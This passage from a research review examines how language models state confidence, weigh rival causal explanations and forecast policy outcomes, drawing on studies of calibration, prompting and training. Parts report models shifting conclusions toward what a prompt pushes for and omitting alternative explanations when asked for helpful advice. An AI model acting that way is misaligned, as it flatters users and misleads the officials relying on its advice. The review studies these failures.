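The models were more accurate when they were more confident, but their accuracy fell much faster than their confidence. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in stated confidence came with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. They were right roughly 80 to 86% of the time when fully confident, so an answer given with 90% confidence was probably right less than two times in three. People who were fully confident did no better, at 81%, but their accuracy fell by only about 5 points for each 10-point drop in confidence.

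In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. They were about 4 points overconfident at the start. Seeing only the model's answer added 4.2 points to that. Seeing its stated confidence as well added 7.6 points, without making people significantly more accurate than the answer alone did. When the model was only 80 to 90% confident, its answers didn't improve people's accuracy but still raised their confidence.

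These questions weren't about cause and effect. They are relevant to how far to trust a model's stated confidence, but not to whether the model considered a rival explanation.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a model abandon its first answer, again with models that are now old. The researchers mostly asked a model which of two figures was a city's latitude. They then told it what a second, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model was, and let it choose again. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

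Gemma 3, a small Google model, changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden from it, but in only 13.1% when the answer was shown. When the answer was shown and nobody contradicted it, the model never changed it. This supports the worry that a model's early commitment to one explanation shapes the rest of its answer.

Contradiction had the opposite effect. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem the probability falls to

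0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice much more weight than agreeing advice, in a way the theorem doesn't justify. An adviser with both habits would hold on to the excess-demand explanation while it worked alone, then give it up too readily when an official objected. A central bank would want it to move in response to diagnostic evidence instead.

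### Recommendations without a rival explanation

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, comes closest to testing whether a model that gives advice considers more than one causal explanation. The study gave four newer models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) six short business cases in which two things were correlated but the evidence couldn't show that one caused the other. In one case, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings. The agents may have made meetings unnecessary, or firms that already wanted fewer meetings may have adopted the agents for that purpose. These are rival causal models because they give different predictions for the next firm that buys the agents.

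Okumura gave the model two prompts for every case. One asked it to examine the data academically, "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for advice on a management decision, in a form the user could present at a meeting. To pass, an answer had to name at least one specific problem with the causal claim, such as reverse causation or a third factor behind both trends; a general reminder to be careful didn't count.

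Between 92% and 100% of each model's answers passed with the academic prompt, compared with 7% to 18% with the management prompt. Nearly all the passes with the management prompt came from one case, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five cases, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 answers passed.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the business setting, because the academic prompt told the models to think about causation and the management prompt didn't. But real clients rarely give that instruction either, and the 1 in 200 figure doesn't depend on the comparison. It matters more that all six cases were in Japanese and about firms adopting AI, and that Okumura noticed the difference between the two kinds of management question only after seeing the results. Claude Opus 4.7 did the marking. Okumura checked 50 of its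 marks by hand and agreed with 90% of them.

The models could produce the missing explanations. When Okumura followed up with one sentence asking them to reconsider the judgment from the perspective of causal relationships, between 71% and 100% of the failed answers improved enough to pass. So a client may hear one explanation even though the model could have supplied others. Okumura suspects that training for helpfulness causes this, much as it may lead models to shift their conclusions to please a client, but the experiment didn't test the cause. Okumura also didn't ask the models for probabilities, so the results don't show how overconfident the advice was as measured by a Brier score.

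### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

The best evidence on AI probabilities for policy questions comes from comparing models with the Clark Center panels, groups of prominent economists who regularly vote on statements about trade, taxes, monetary policy and finance. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 885 of these statements to 15 models. Each model had to choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", explain it in one or two sentences, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. An answer counted as right if it matched the experts' most common vote.

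All 15 models were more confident than their results justified. The table shows five of them, with confidence converted to percentages.

| | Stated confidence | Matched the most common vote | Gap (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 3.8 | 0.238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 6.0 | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 61.2% | 19.2 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.5% | 56.0% | 19.5 | 0.286 |
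| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 38.9 | 0.396 |
| Human experts | 57.8% | 52.4% | 5.4 | 0.321 |

The five models varied widely. GPT-5.2's confidence nearly matched its accuracy, while Grok 4.1 was the most confident and the least accurate. The overconfidence that Sun and colleagues measured also appears in these newer models, but it is much smaller in the best of them. The tasks differ too much for the two sets of figures to show a trend.

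A model that gave 50% confidence every time would have a Brier score of 0.25, and only GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. All 15 models would have scored better if each had used its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Their confidence ratings did too little to separate the answers that matched from those that didn't.

Thirteen of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists. This is weaker evidence in the models' favor than it seems, because the test rewards agreement with the majority. It counts an economist with good reasons for a minority view as wrong, and the panel's most confident members often held minority views. It also suits models, which learn from large amounts of text in which the majority view is presumably the easiest to find.

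The models did worst on the questions where a bank or ministry would most want advice. Their errors grew with the experts' disagreement, and on the most contested topics, particularly in finance and macroeconomics, their accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high. When experts were divided, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most, and Grok 4.1 hardly lowered its confidence at all. "Right" is also hardest to interpret on these questions, because the most common vote may come from less than half the panel.

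The models had little chance to avoid settling on one explanation, because they had to choose one answer and defend it in a sentence or two. They could still answer "uncertain", and did so 12.5% of the time, compared with about 26% for economists who gave an opinion. On average, two models gave the same answer 69% of the time, while two economists did so 39% of the time. On the most contested questions, the figures were 61% and 31%. A minister who consults several models may therefore hear less disagreement than exists among economists.

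It is less clear that the models rely on one school of thought. Most of them matched the votes of economists from market-oriented institutions, such as the University of Chicago, slightly more often than those of economists from Harvard, MIT or Berkeley. Yet when Gürdal and Torul had Claude imitate three well-known economists, 14 of the 15 models reasoned about disputed questions more like the imitation of Daron Acemoglu, of MIT, than the imitation of John Cochrane, of the Hoover Institution. The second finding depends on how accurately Claude imitated the two men.

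Gürdal and Torul also compared each model's stated confidence with how ambiguous its written reasoning was, and found no significant relationship for 12 of the 15 models. The written reasoning was only one or two sentences long, which leaves little to measure, and most of the models ran without the extended reasoning that current systems often use. But the result fits the concern that nothing in a model's basic training links its stated confidence to the argument it has just written.

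### A war as the models read it

Strategic questions are harder to score because each crisis happens only once and the models' training data may include the outcomes of past ones. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) avoided the second problem by using the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States that began in late February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each, they gave the models only news published before that moment, then asked for an analysis and a probability.

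The first moment came the day before American and Israeli strikes began. The United States had assembled a very large force in the region, while mediators reported progress in talks in Geneva. One explanation was that the force had committed the United States to act, because withdrawing it without major concessions would destroy American credibility, so strikes would probably follow. The other was that the force was a bargaining tool and the talks were the real policy. These are rival causal models of the deployment. A government deciding whether to offer a last-minute concession would expect it to achieve little under the first model, but under the second it might avert a war.

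When Li and colleagues asked whether the United States would strike, the models relied mainly on the commitment explanation. When they asked whether it might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash switched to the other explanation and gave diplomacy a higher probability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Claude used the commitment explanation both times. Each question was asked in a separate conversation, so nothing required a model's answers to be consistent. Support theory describes a similar effect in people, where the wording of a question determines which considerations come to mind.

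One outcome can't show that Claude had the better causal model. Its consistency looks good in hindsight because the strikes came the next day, but an adviser who always applies one explanation will look consistent whether or not the explanation is right.

Claude and GPT-5.4 often listed drivers, constraints and alternative scenarios separately, while Gemini and Qwen tended to combine everything into one storyline. This difference in presentation generally had little effect on their overall judgments. A list of scenarios does not test a causal model if the scenarios only describe different circumstances within it, as the Bank of England's partly did.

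When the models did disagree, it was often because they weighted one kind of evidence differently. Gemini rated the chance of Britain joining the war directly as moderate to high because opposition politicians were calling for it. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the government's decision to stay out of the first strikes and the absence of British warships in the Gulf.

Over the 11 moments, the models' accounts moved from quick containment towards a long regional conflict. The models had no memory of their earlier answers, so this shift doesn't show an adviser changing its mind as evidence arrives. They read a file of recent news from scratch for each question, and the researchers left out the oldest articles once the file reached a size limit. Li and colleagues praise the models' strategic reasoning based on a close reading of their answers, but a persuasive analysis can still come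 with a badly calibrated probability.

### Probabilities that were too low

Not every test finds models overconfident. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (October 2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug makes a gene less active in a certain kind of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis.

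Given a random pair of one true and one false hypothesis, both models assigned the true one a higher probability about three times in four. But their probabilities were too low overall, and their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every hypothesis a 50% probability.

Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, meaning that hypotheses proved true more often than the models' probabilities implied. But a model that assigns a 20% probability to hypotheses that are true 40% of the time also assigns too high a probability to their being false, which would count as overconfidence in the bank's adviser.

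The low probabilities may partly reflect how the researchers built the test. They balanced the original data so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true. A model that starts from a low probability for hypotheses of this kind therefore loses points, even though that starting point may be sensible in a laboratory. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. A central bank can't give its adviser a similar starting probability, because nobody knows how often explanations of inflation turn out to be right.

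The models also overreacted to individual results. The researchers measured this by comparing how far each result moved a model's probability with how far it should have moved, on the scale of the logarithm of the odds. If a model moves twice as far as it should on that scale, a result that justifies going from 50% to 60% takes it to 69%. Every model the researchers tested without extra training overreacted to some degree. Kumaran and colleagues had seen older models overreact to contradiction, so the problem has not disappeared, although the tasks are very different. A model can start too low and still move too far each time it learns something. (Training with a proper scoring rule reduced both errors.)

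These tests measure how models respond to evidence for or against one causal claim at a time, but they don't measure how models divide probability among several explanations.

### What a model learns from comparisons

One possible source of distorted probabilities is post-training. Developers often collect judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce answers like the winners. A common way of turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If two candidates have scores a and b, the first should win with probability

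a / (a + b)

This works for ranking answers, but the scores can be badly wrong as probabilities of events. Suppose that inflation ends up at 2% half the time, at 4% half the time, and never at 3%. A judge who knows what happened sees two of these three figures and picks the one closer to the truth. In every pairing, each figure wins half the time. For example, 3% beats 2% when inflation was 4% and loses to it when inflation was 2%. The formula fits these results best when all three scores are equal, so the model learns to give 3% a probability of one third even though it never happens and the judge was always truthful. More comparisons would only bring the model closer to this wrong answer.

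Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, showed the effect in a small language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube. The researchers could list every variation of the simulation, so they knew the true probabilities. Before training on the judge's comparisons, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points in new layouts. After Bradley-Terry training with a truthful judge, it gave 33 to 43 points of probability to outcomes that never occurred in the given situation. Training on the same comparisons with a formula that accounted for how the judge decided kept that figure at or below 1.4 points, so the comparisons contained enough information and the error came from the Bradley-Terry formula.

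This proves that the distortion can happen, but not that it explains the overconfidence of commercial models. The experiment used one small model and took its probabilities directly as the scores, whereas chatbot developers usually apply the comparisons to whole answers. They also use other rewards, including some that depend only on whether an answer is right, regardless of how confident it was. Those rewards could cause overconfidence in a different way.

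The example does show that honest comparisons don't always lead to honest probabilities. People who judge policy advice are in a worse position than the robot's judge, who knew what had happened. When they compare two answers about a rate rise, they usually have to choose before anyone knows where inflation will end up, and they never see what it would have been without the rise.

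## Does it help to ask a model for rival explanations?

In Okumura's business cases, a single follow-up sentence got models to name most of the alternative explanations they had left out. Current models are fairly good at producing explanations, and structured techniques help most of them do better when the task allows several answers. But the evidence on whether they can turn those explanations into better probabilities is mostly discouraging. Prompts that ask for several views have barely changed forecasting accuracy, and two that sound sensible made it worse.

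### Producing the explanations

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a test for the stage of an inquiry after the facts have been gathered but before anyone has reached a conclusion. If a company's servers start failing, for example, the logs may fit either a memory leak or a deadlock between services. These are rival causal models because adding memory would delay the next failure if the cause were a leak but would have no effect if it were a deadlock.

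Experts usually write their reports once they know the answer, so the researchers had to remove it. They collected research papers, company filings, accident reports and engineers' accounts of computer failures. A program built on GPT-5.4 reconstructed each case as it stood before the conclusion, keeping the measurements and timelines but removing statements about causes. Another program checked whether the text still gave away the answer and sent it back for revision if it did. This produced 988 cases, and human experts checked 60 of them and passed 92%.

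Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses. They had to give one per case in biomedicine, machine learning and social science, but could give several in finance, computer failures and accidents. A separate model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair once in each order. It considered how well the facts supported each hypothesis and, where there were several, how much they differed. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties converted the verdicts into ratings, starting from 1,500. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 received the highest ratings.

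In a second round, the models could choose from 12 techniques adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts and apply several in sequence. One was Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, Heuer's table of hypotheses and evidence. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, and its share of comparisons won rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 points, and its share fell from 72% to 57%. A model's initial strength barely predicted whether the techniques would help it.

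The type of task mattered more. Averaged over all 15 models, the techniques lowered scores by about 25 points in the three fields that required a single hypothesis and raised them by about 25 in the three that allowed several. Twelve models scored lower in the first group, and eleven scored higher in the second. Without Kimi K2.5, the average gain falls to about 16 points. The two groups also differ in subject matter, so the number of hypotheses allowed may not fully explain the difference.

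Zhong and colleagues found another possible reason for the losses when they read the models' working notes. In several cases, a model identified a number of plausible explanations but submitted only a few. They call this "candidate compression" and didn't count how often it happened. A central bank's adviser might compare excess demand, the energy shock and expectations in its notes, then report only on demand. The bank can guard against this by requiring the final answer to include every explanation, with its weight and prediction.

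These ratings measure quality as it appeared to a judge who had only the facts available before the conclusion. The judge's overall ranking of the models closely matched human experts' ranking, though less closely in biomedicine. A second AI judge produced a similar ranking but agreed with the first on only about two thirds of individual comparisons.

Nobody scored the hypotheses for truth, but Zhong and colleagues entered the hypotheses from the original documents as an anonymous competitor. These came fourth, behind the three leading models. In the accident cases they came second, even though they were drawn from official investigations. A model can therefore do well in HypoArena without naming the cause that investigators found.

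### Thirty-eight ways to ask

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether prompts improve models' probabilities. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models had no access to news. A control prompt simply asked for a probability. The other 37 prompts added or changed an instruction, and several asked for more than one view.

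| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| List reasons why the outcome is likely and unlikely | −0.009 |
| Imagine that it happened, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Estimate from several groups of similar events | −0.004 |
| Simulate a three-turn debate | −0.003 |
| Simulate a dialogue between two people who disagree | +0.009 |
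| Reason in three different ways and find the most consistent answer | +0.009 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 |

Lower scores are better, so the first five instructions seem to help slightly, but none of those changes was statistically significant. Only the last two instructions had a statistically significant effect, and both made the forecasts worse. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so a rise of 0.03 brought them close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

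The fourth instruction in the table comes closest to the bank's calculation. The model had to estimate a probability from each group of similar events and combine these probabilities, giving more weight to the groups most informative about the case. This is a weighted average, but over sets of past events rather than causal models.

The study could have missed a small improvement, such as 0.01, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.0055. But it would very probably have detected an improvement of 0.0256, which the bank's adviser could expect from replacing the excess-demand forecast with the average of all three. Either the prompts did not make the models average over rival explanations, or the models' forecast errors did not come from relying on one explanation.

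Many of the questions also left little room for rival explanations. One asked whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher on 15 December than a week earlier. The study is therefore stronger evidence about forecasting in general than about contested policy questions.

The instructions that appeared to help most were about past frequencies. Asking the model how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases lowered the score by 0.014, and asking for the historical frequency first lowered it by 0.011. Both reductions were significant in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models, but not in the main analysis. An adviser can follow either instruction without considering any causal model.

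### Why two instructions did harm

The harmful prompts resemble advice a careful human forecaster might give. One told the model to "start with a prior probability based on historical data or general knowledge" and then update it for each new piece of information. The other told it to "generate 5 candidate answers", assess their strengths and weaknesses, and "select the most promising answer".

Unlike averaging, selecting one answer discards the rest. In the bank's example, an adviser who considers all three explanations but reports only the favourite's prediction gives the same 0.8 as one who never thought of the others. The selection prompt was a request for candidate answers rather than explanations, but it has the same flaw.

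Another possible reason is that the two prompts made the forecasts more extreme. With the control prompt, forecasts averaged 13.4 percentage points from 50%. The Bayesian reasoning prompt increased this to 19.9 points and the selection prompt to 17.5. But chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the models to reason step by step, increased it to 17.2 points without making the forecasts less accurate.

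A little algebra shows how much of the harm extremeness can explain. If a forecast is a distance d from 50%, its Brier score is

0.25 + d² − d

when it is on the right side of 50%, and

0.25 + d² + d

when it is on the wrong side. A forecast of 80% has a d of 0.3 and scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Moving away from 50% always costs d², and it pays only if the move is towards the right answer often enough.

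Schoenegger and colleagues report the mean and spread of the forecasts for each prompt, so the two parts can be estimated separately. The table compares three prompts with the control. It uses simple averages, which differ slightly from the adjusted figures above.

| Instruction | Added cost of extremeness | Added movement towards the right answer | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.027 | 0.002 | +0.025 |
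| Propose, evaluate, select | 0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.017 | 0.033 | −0.016 |

Nearly all the harm from Bayesian reasoning came from making forecasts more extreme without improving their direction. Added extremeness accounts for only about half the harm from the selection prompt, which also moved forecasts away from the right answer. Step-by-step reasoning made forecasts about as extreme as the selection prompt did, but mostly moved them in the right direction.

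Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. The lack of news may have made this worse, because a model with nothing new to read can only "update" on what it already knows, some of which it may have used to choose its starting probability. Suppose it starts at 50% and recalls a fact that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. It should move to 67%, but if it states the fact in two ways and counts both, it reaches 80%.

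In a second study, the researchers combined prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No combination significantly improved on the control. One prompt, which experienced human forecasters had written for an earlier project, worsened the Brier score by 0.023. With this prompt, the model had to think of two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, estimate the odds given each one, and then settle on overall odds.

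The bank's adviser can combine 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 into an overall forecast only because it also has a weight for each explanation. The forecasters' prompt didn't ask how likely each statement was, so the model had to guess how much each conditional estimate should count. A prompt for rival causal models should ask for both the probability of each explanation and the forecast if that explanation is true, and leave the calculation to a program.

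### Newer models

All these models are well out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the full set of prompts on current ones. Several narrower tests give some idea of what has changed.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 prediction-market questions, again with nothing to read. On events after their training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer or larger versions were not significantly better. The study didn't compare prompts, but it suggests that better models alone won't improve forecasts made from memory much. Schoenegger and colleagues tested their prompts in that same setting.

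Two other tests did vary the prompt. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, a 2025 study of models such as GPT-4.1 and o3, the models forecast better when asked directly than when asked to write a narrative about the future. Igoe and colleagues told newer models to start from 50%, with mixed results.

Support theory suggested a test in which a model is asked about each possibility separately and the probabilities are added up. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) did this with the four options of multiple-choice questions, where the total should be 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, the average total was roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When each was presented as the user's answer, the total fell to 135% to 243%.

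A bank that asks about its three explanations in separate conversations should therefore expect the probabilities to add up to far more than one. It can reduce the excess by presenting each explanation as someone else's, and then rescale the answers so they add up to one. Rescaling won't correct for uneven attention to the explanations.

Asking for a rival explanation may also hint at the answer the user wants. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most often right under neutral prompts were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when a prompt pushed in one direction. If a bank asks only for the best case for the supply shock and its adviser then gives that explanation more weight, the bank can't tell whether the change reflects the strength of the argument or just the request. It can check by asking for the best case for each explanation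 in separate conversations. If the adviser favours whichever explanation it has just defended, it is responding to the request.

Developers of forecasting systems still use such prompts. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent trained by reinforcement learning, with instructions to work out how likely each realistic scenario is and then ask what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong. These instructions address the gap in the human forecasters' prompt, which asked for scenarios but not their weights. They also tell the agent to do the computable parts of the problem explicitly.

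### Making the model keep a record

A prompt leaves the model free to forget its own analysis by the time it writes a probability. An alternative is to make it keep a structured record and revise that record as it reads. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting agent that does this. The agent works in up to ten steps:

1. It reads the question, along with the current market price if the question comes from a prediction market.
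2. It writes down a probability, how confident it is, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open.
3. It searches the web, opens a page or looks up data.
4. It revises the record in the light of what it finds, and repeats the process until it is ready to submit a forecast.

The full system runs five times on each question and combines the results. Murphy tested it on 400 questions from the autumn of 2025, using software to filter out web pages that revealed the outcomes. It had the best overall score of the systems compared and was the only one that did significantly better than a simple baseline, which used the market price where there was one and past frequencies elsewhere.

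Murphy ran the same agent without the record to isolate the record's effect. The table shows results on the prediction-market questions, converted to Brier scores. The market price alone scored about 0.034.

| | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

Both Gemini models did much better with the record. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, but that could be chance. The record made little difference to any of the three models on the other questions, which were about figures such as share prices and temperatures.

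Without the record, all three agents did worse than if they had repeated the market price they were shown. The record may have helped the Gemini models by keeping their forecasts from straying too far from that price. With the record, their five forecasts for each question also became much more alike, and the typical spread on market questions fell from about 10 percentage points to 3. Staying near the market price can't be the whole explanation, because with the record they did better than that price. Murphy also suggests that the record may have led to better searches, but couldn't test that.

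The record lists evidence for and against a single event and gives one probability, but it contains no rival causal models. One of Murphy's examples shows how a rival model can enter anyway. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the change. In one run, the agent lowered its estimate to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, then raised it to 65% after reading about the order and finding that Google Maps had changed its label. The estimate stayed at 65% for several more searches.

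Just before submitting, the agent considered how WorldAtlas makes its maps. If the site took them from a service such as Google, the new name would appear automatically. But the site seemed to use fixed images that someone had to redraw, which could take years. The agent had found the relevant facts earlier but had not yet drawn this conclusion. It lowered its forecast to 28%, and the name did not appear in time. The agent missed this explanation in its other four runs, and the average forecast across all five was 57%. Murphy chose this example to illustrate the process, so it doesn't show how often reconsidering late helps.

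### Having the model supply the likelihoods

Murphy also tried a more conventional method, in which a program applied Bayes' theorem and a language model only judged the evidence. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen and, in a separate call, how typical it would be if the event were not. The program added half a point to each rating, so that a zero couldn't produce an infinite ratio, and divided one by the other. Because search results often repeat the same facts, it also raised the ratio to a power below one before updating the odds.

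Suppose the probability is 50% and the ratings are 8 and 3. The ratio is 8.5 / 3.5 = 2.43. Raising it to the power 0.35, the exponent that worked best in several versions, gives 1.36, so the probability rises to 58%. Without the exponent, it would rise to 71%.

On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of about 0.117, better than the 0.136 for the starting probabilities but worse than the 0.088 for the agent that wrote down a new probability after each search. The explicit method had an advantage in this comparison, because Murphy chose the power that gave it the best score on the same questions. In one version the best power was zero, which means the program did best by ignoring the ratings.

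This result is discouraging for an adviser that must recognise diagnostic evidence, because recognising it takes much the same kind of judgment as Murphy asked of the model. The result also makes it unlikely that poor arithmetic was the only problem with the Bayesian prompt in the earlier study, since here a program did the arithmetic. A stronger model might give better ratings than Gemini 3 Flash, and rating the evidence under a detailed causal model may be easier than rating it under a bare "yes" or "no".

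### Networks of causes

A Bayesian network is a more explicit way to write down a model. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. If the arrows stand for causes, a program can use the network to calculate what an intervention would do.

Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used such networks for a different purpose, to predict outcomes from features of people's forecasts. The networks contained no language model and no theory of why states act as they do. The data were nearly 700,000 forecasts on 303 questions from the tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The features were each forecast's distance from the crowd's forecast, the probability itself, the number of days left, and the forecaster's past accuracy. Martin added the features one at a time, and compared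 networks that learned connections between them with networks that treated them as independent.

Both kinds of network ranked outcomes better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But a weighted average of the forecasts did better than either network once it was adjusted to be more extreme, for example from 0.64 to about 0.70. Martin suspects that the networks lost information because they had to sort each feature into a few categories. The study shows that an elaborate model may not beat a simple average, but it doesn't test whether an adviser benefits from modelling causes.

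*CHAIN* (2026) comes closer, because it combines a language model with a graph of causes. The language model reads material from the graph, including possible causal chains and contradictions, and gives probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes. The system also calculates a probability from scored causal chains. With three models, *CHAIN* had lower Brier scores than direct prompting. It differs from direct prompting in several ways, so the improvement could come from the additional information, the repeated rounds of reasoning or the causal structure.

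### Laying out competing arguments

Other tools help people inspect the arguments for and against a claim. In *MArgE* (2025), several language models each write up to three arguments supporting or attacking a claim, then up to three arguments for or against each of those. Another model scores them, and the system combines the scores. An official can see which arguments a conclusion depends on and challenge them.

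An argument structure helps only if it suits the task. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compared ways of building and using such structures. For decisions made after a debate, a method that gave arguments numerical strengths beat the other argument-structure methods. For checking facts against retrieved documents, a method that settled conflicts between sources by their credibility beat its baselines.

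Another weak point is that developers usually rely on a second language model to check argument diagrams. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, found that a model detected nearly all structural faults, such as arguments that supported each other in a circle. But it also marked almost one in ten correct diagrams as faulty and sometimes gave different results for the same diagram. An ordinary program can find structural faults exactly and much faster, though it can't judge whether an argument is convincing.

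In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the user more control. Their tool divides an argument into parts, including the claim, the evidence, the assumption that connects them and the conditions under which the claim might fail. A language model can suggest changes, but they are added to the argument only if the user accepts them.

This could help a bank see where two explanations differ. Two advisers may agree that wages are rising quickly, but one assumes this is a sign of excess demand, while the other assumes that workers are catching up after an energy shock. Both explanations fit the evidence, so more reports of rising wages won't show which is right. The bank needs to find out whether wages are rising most where employers are short of staff or where workers' pay has fallen furthest behind prices. Vink and colleagues tried the tool with only four professionals and studied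 how they reasoned with it, not whether they reached better conclusions.

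## Can training teach a model to hold several explanations?

Training can teach a language model to give several answers with sensible probabilities and to revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. The experiments so far cover trivia, diagnosis, flight bookings and biology, and none trained a language model on rival causal models of a policy question. Better calibration usually carries over to new subjects, but the ability to pick out the true answer does so much less.

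### Why rewarding right answers leads to commitment

Developers often use reinforcement learning on questions with known answers to train models to reason. A program compares the model's answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is p.

Suppose the questions were about the causes of past inflation, and economists had somehow settled every case. In one type of case, given the evidence, the cause is excess demand with probability 0.5, a supply shock with probability 0.3 and expectations with probability 0.2. A model that always answers "excess demand" earns an average reward of 0.5, while one that names each explanation as often as it is true earns only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Training therefore favours the model that never mentions the other two explanations, even though it is wrong half the time.

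The reward also doesn't depend on confidence. "Excess demand, 50% sure" earns as much as "excess demand, 99% sure", so the model isn't penalized for sounding certain. "I can't tell" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model isn't penalized for guessing either.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the program subtracts the Brier score of that confidence from the reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². With a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

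p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves 2pq − q², which is the same as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. The average reward is then p², which rises with p. So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. In the inflation case, "excess demand" has a 50% chance of being right, so its average reward is 0.25 if the model reports 50%, 0.16 if it reports 80% and zero if it reports 100%. "Supply shock" has a 30% chance, so its average reward is 0.09 if the model reports 30%.

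The formula has to keep the reward for correct answers. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could be exploited in this way.

Some other proper scoring rules have the same weakness even with the reward for being right. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under that rule, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. An honest answer would need about a 65% chance of being right to score above 0 on average. This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues proved that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties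 can work, provided the reward for being right is large enough.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with 20,000 trivia questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also shows the average results on six other sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by stated confidence.

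| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
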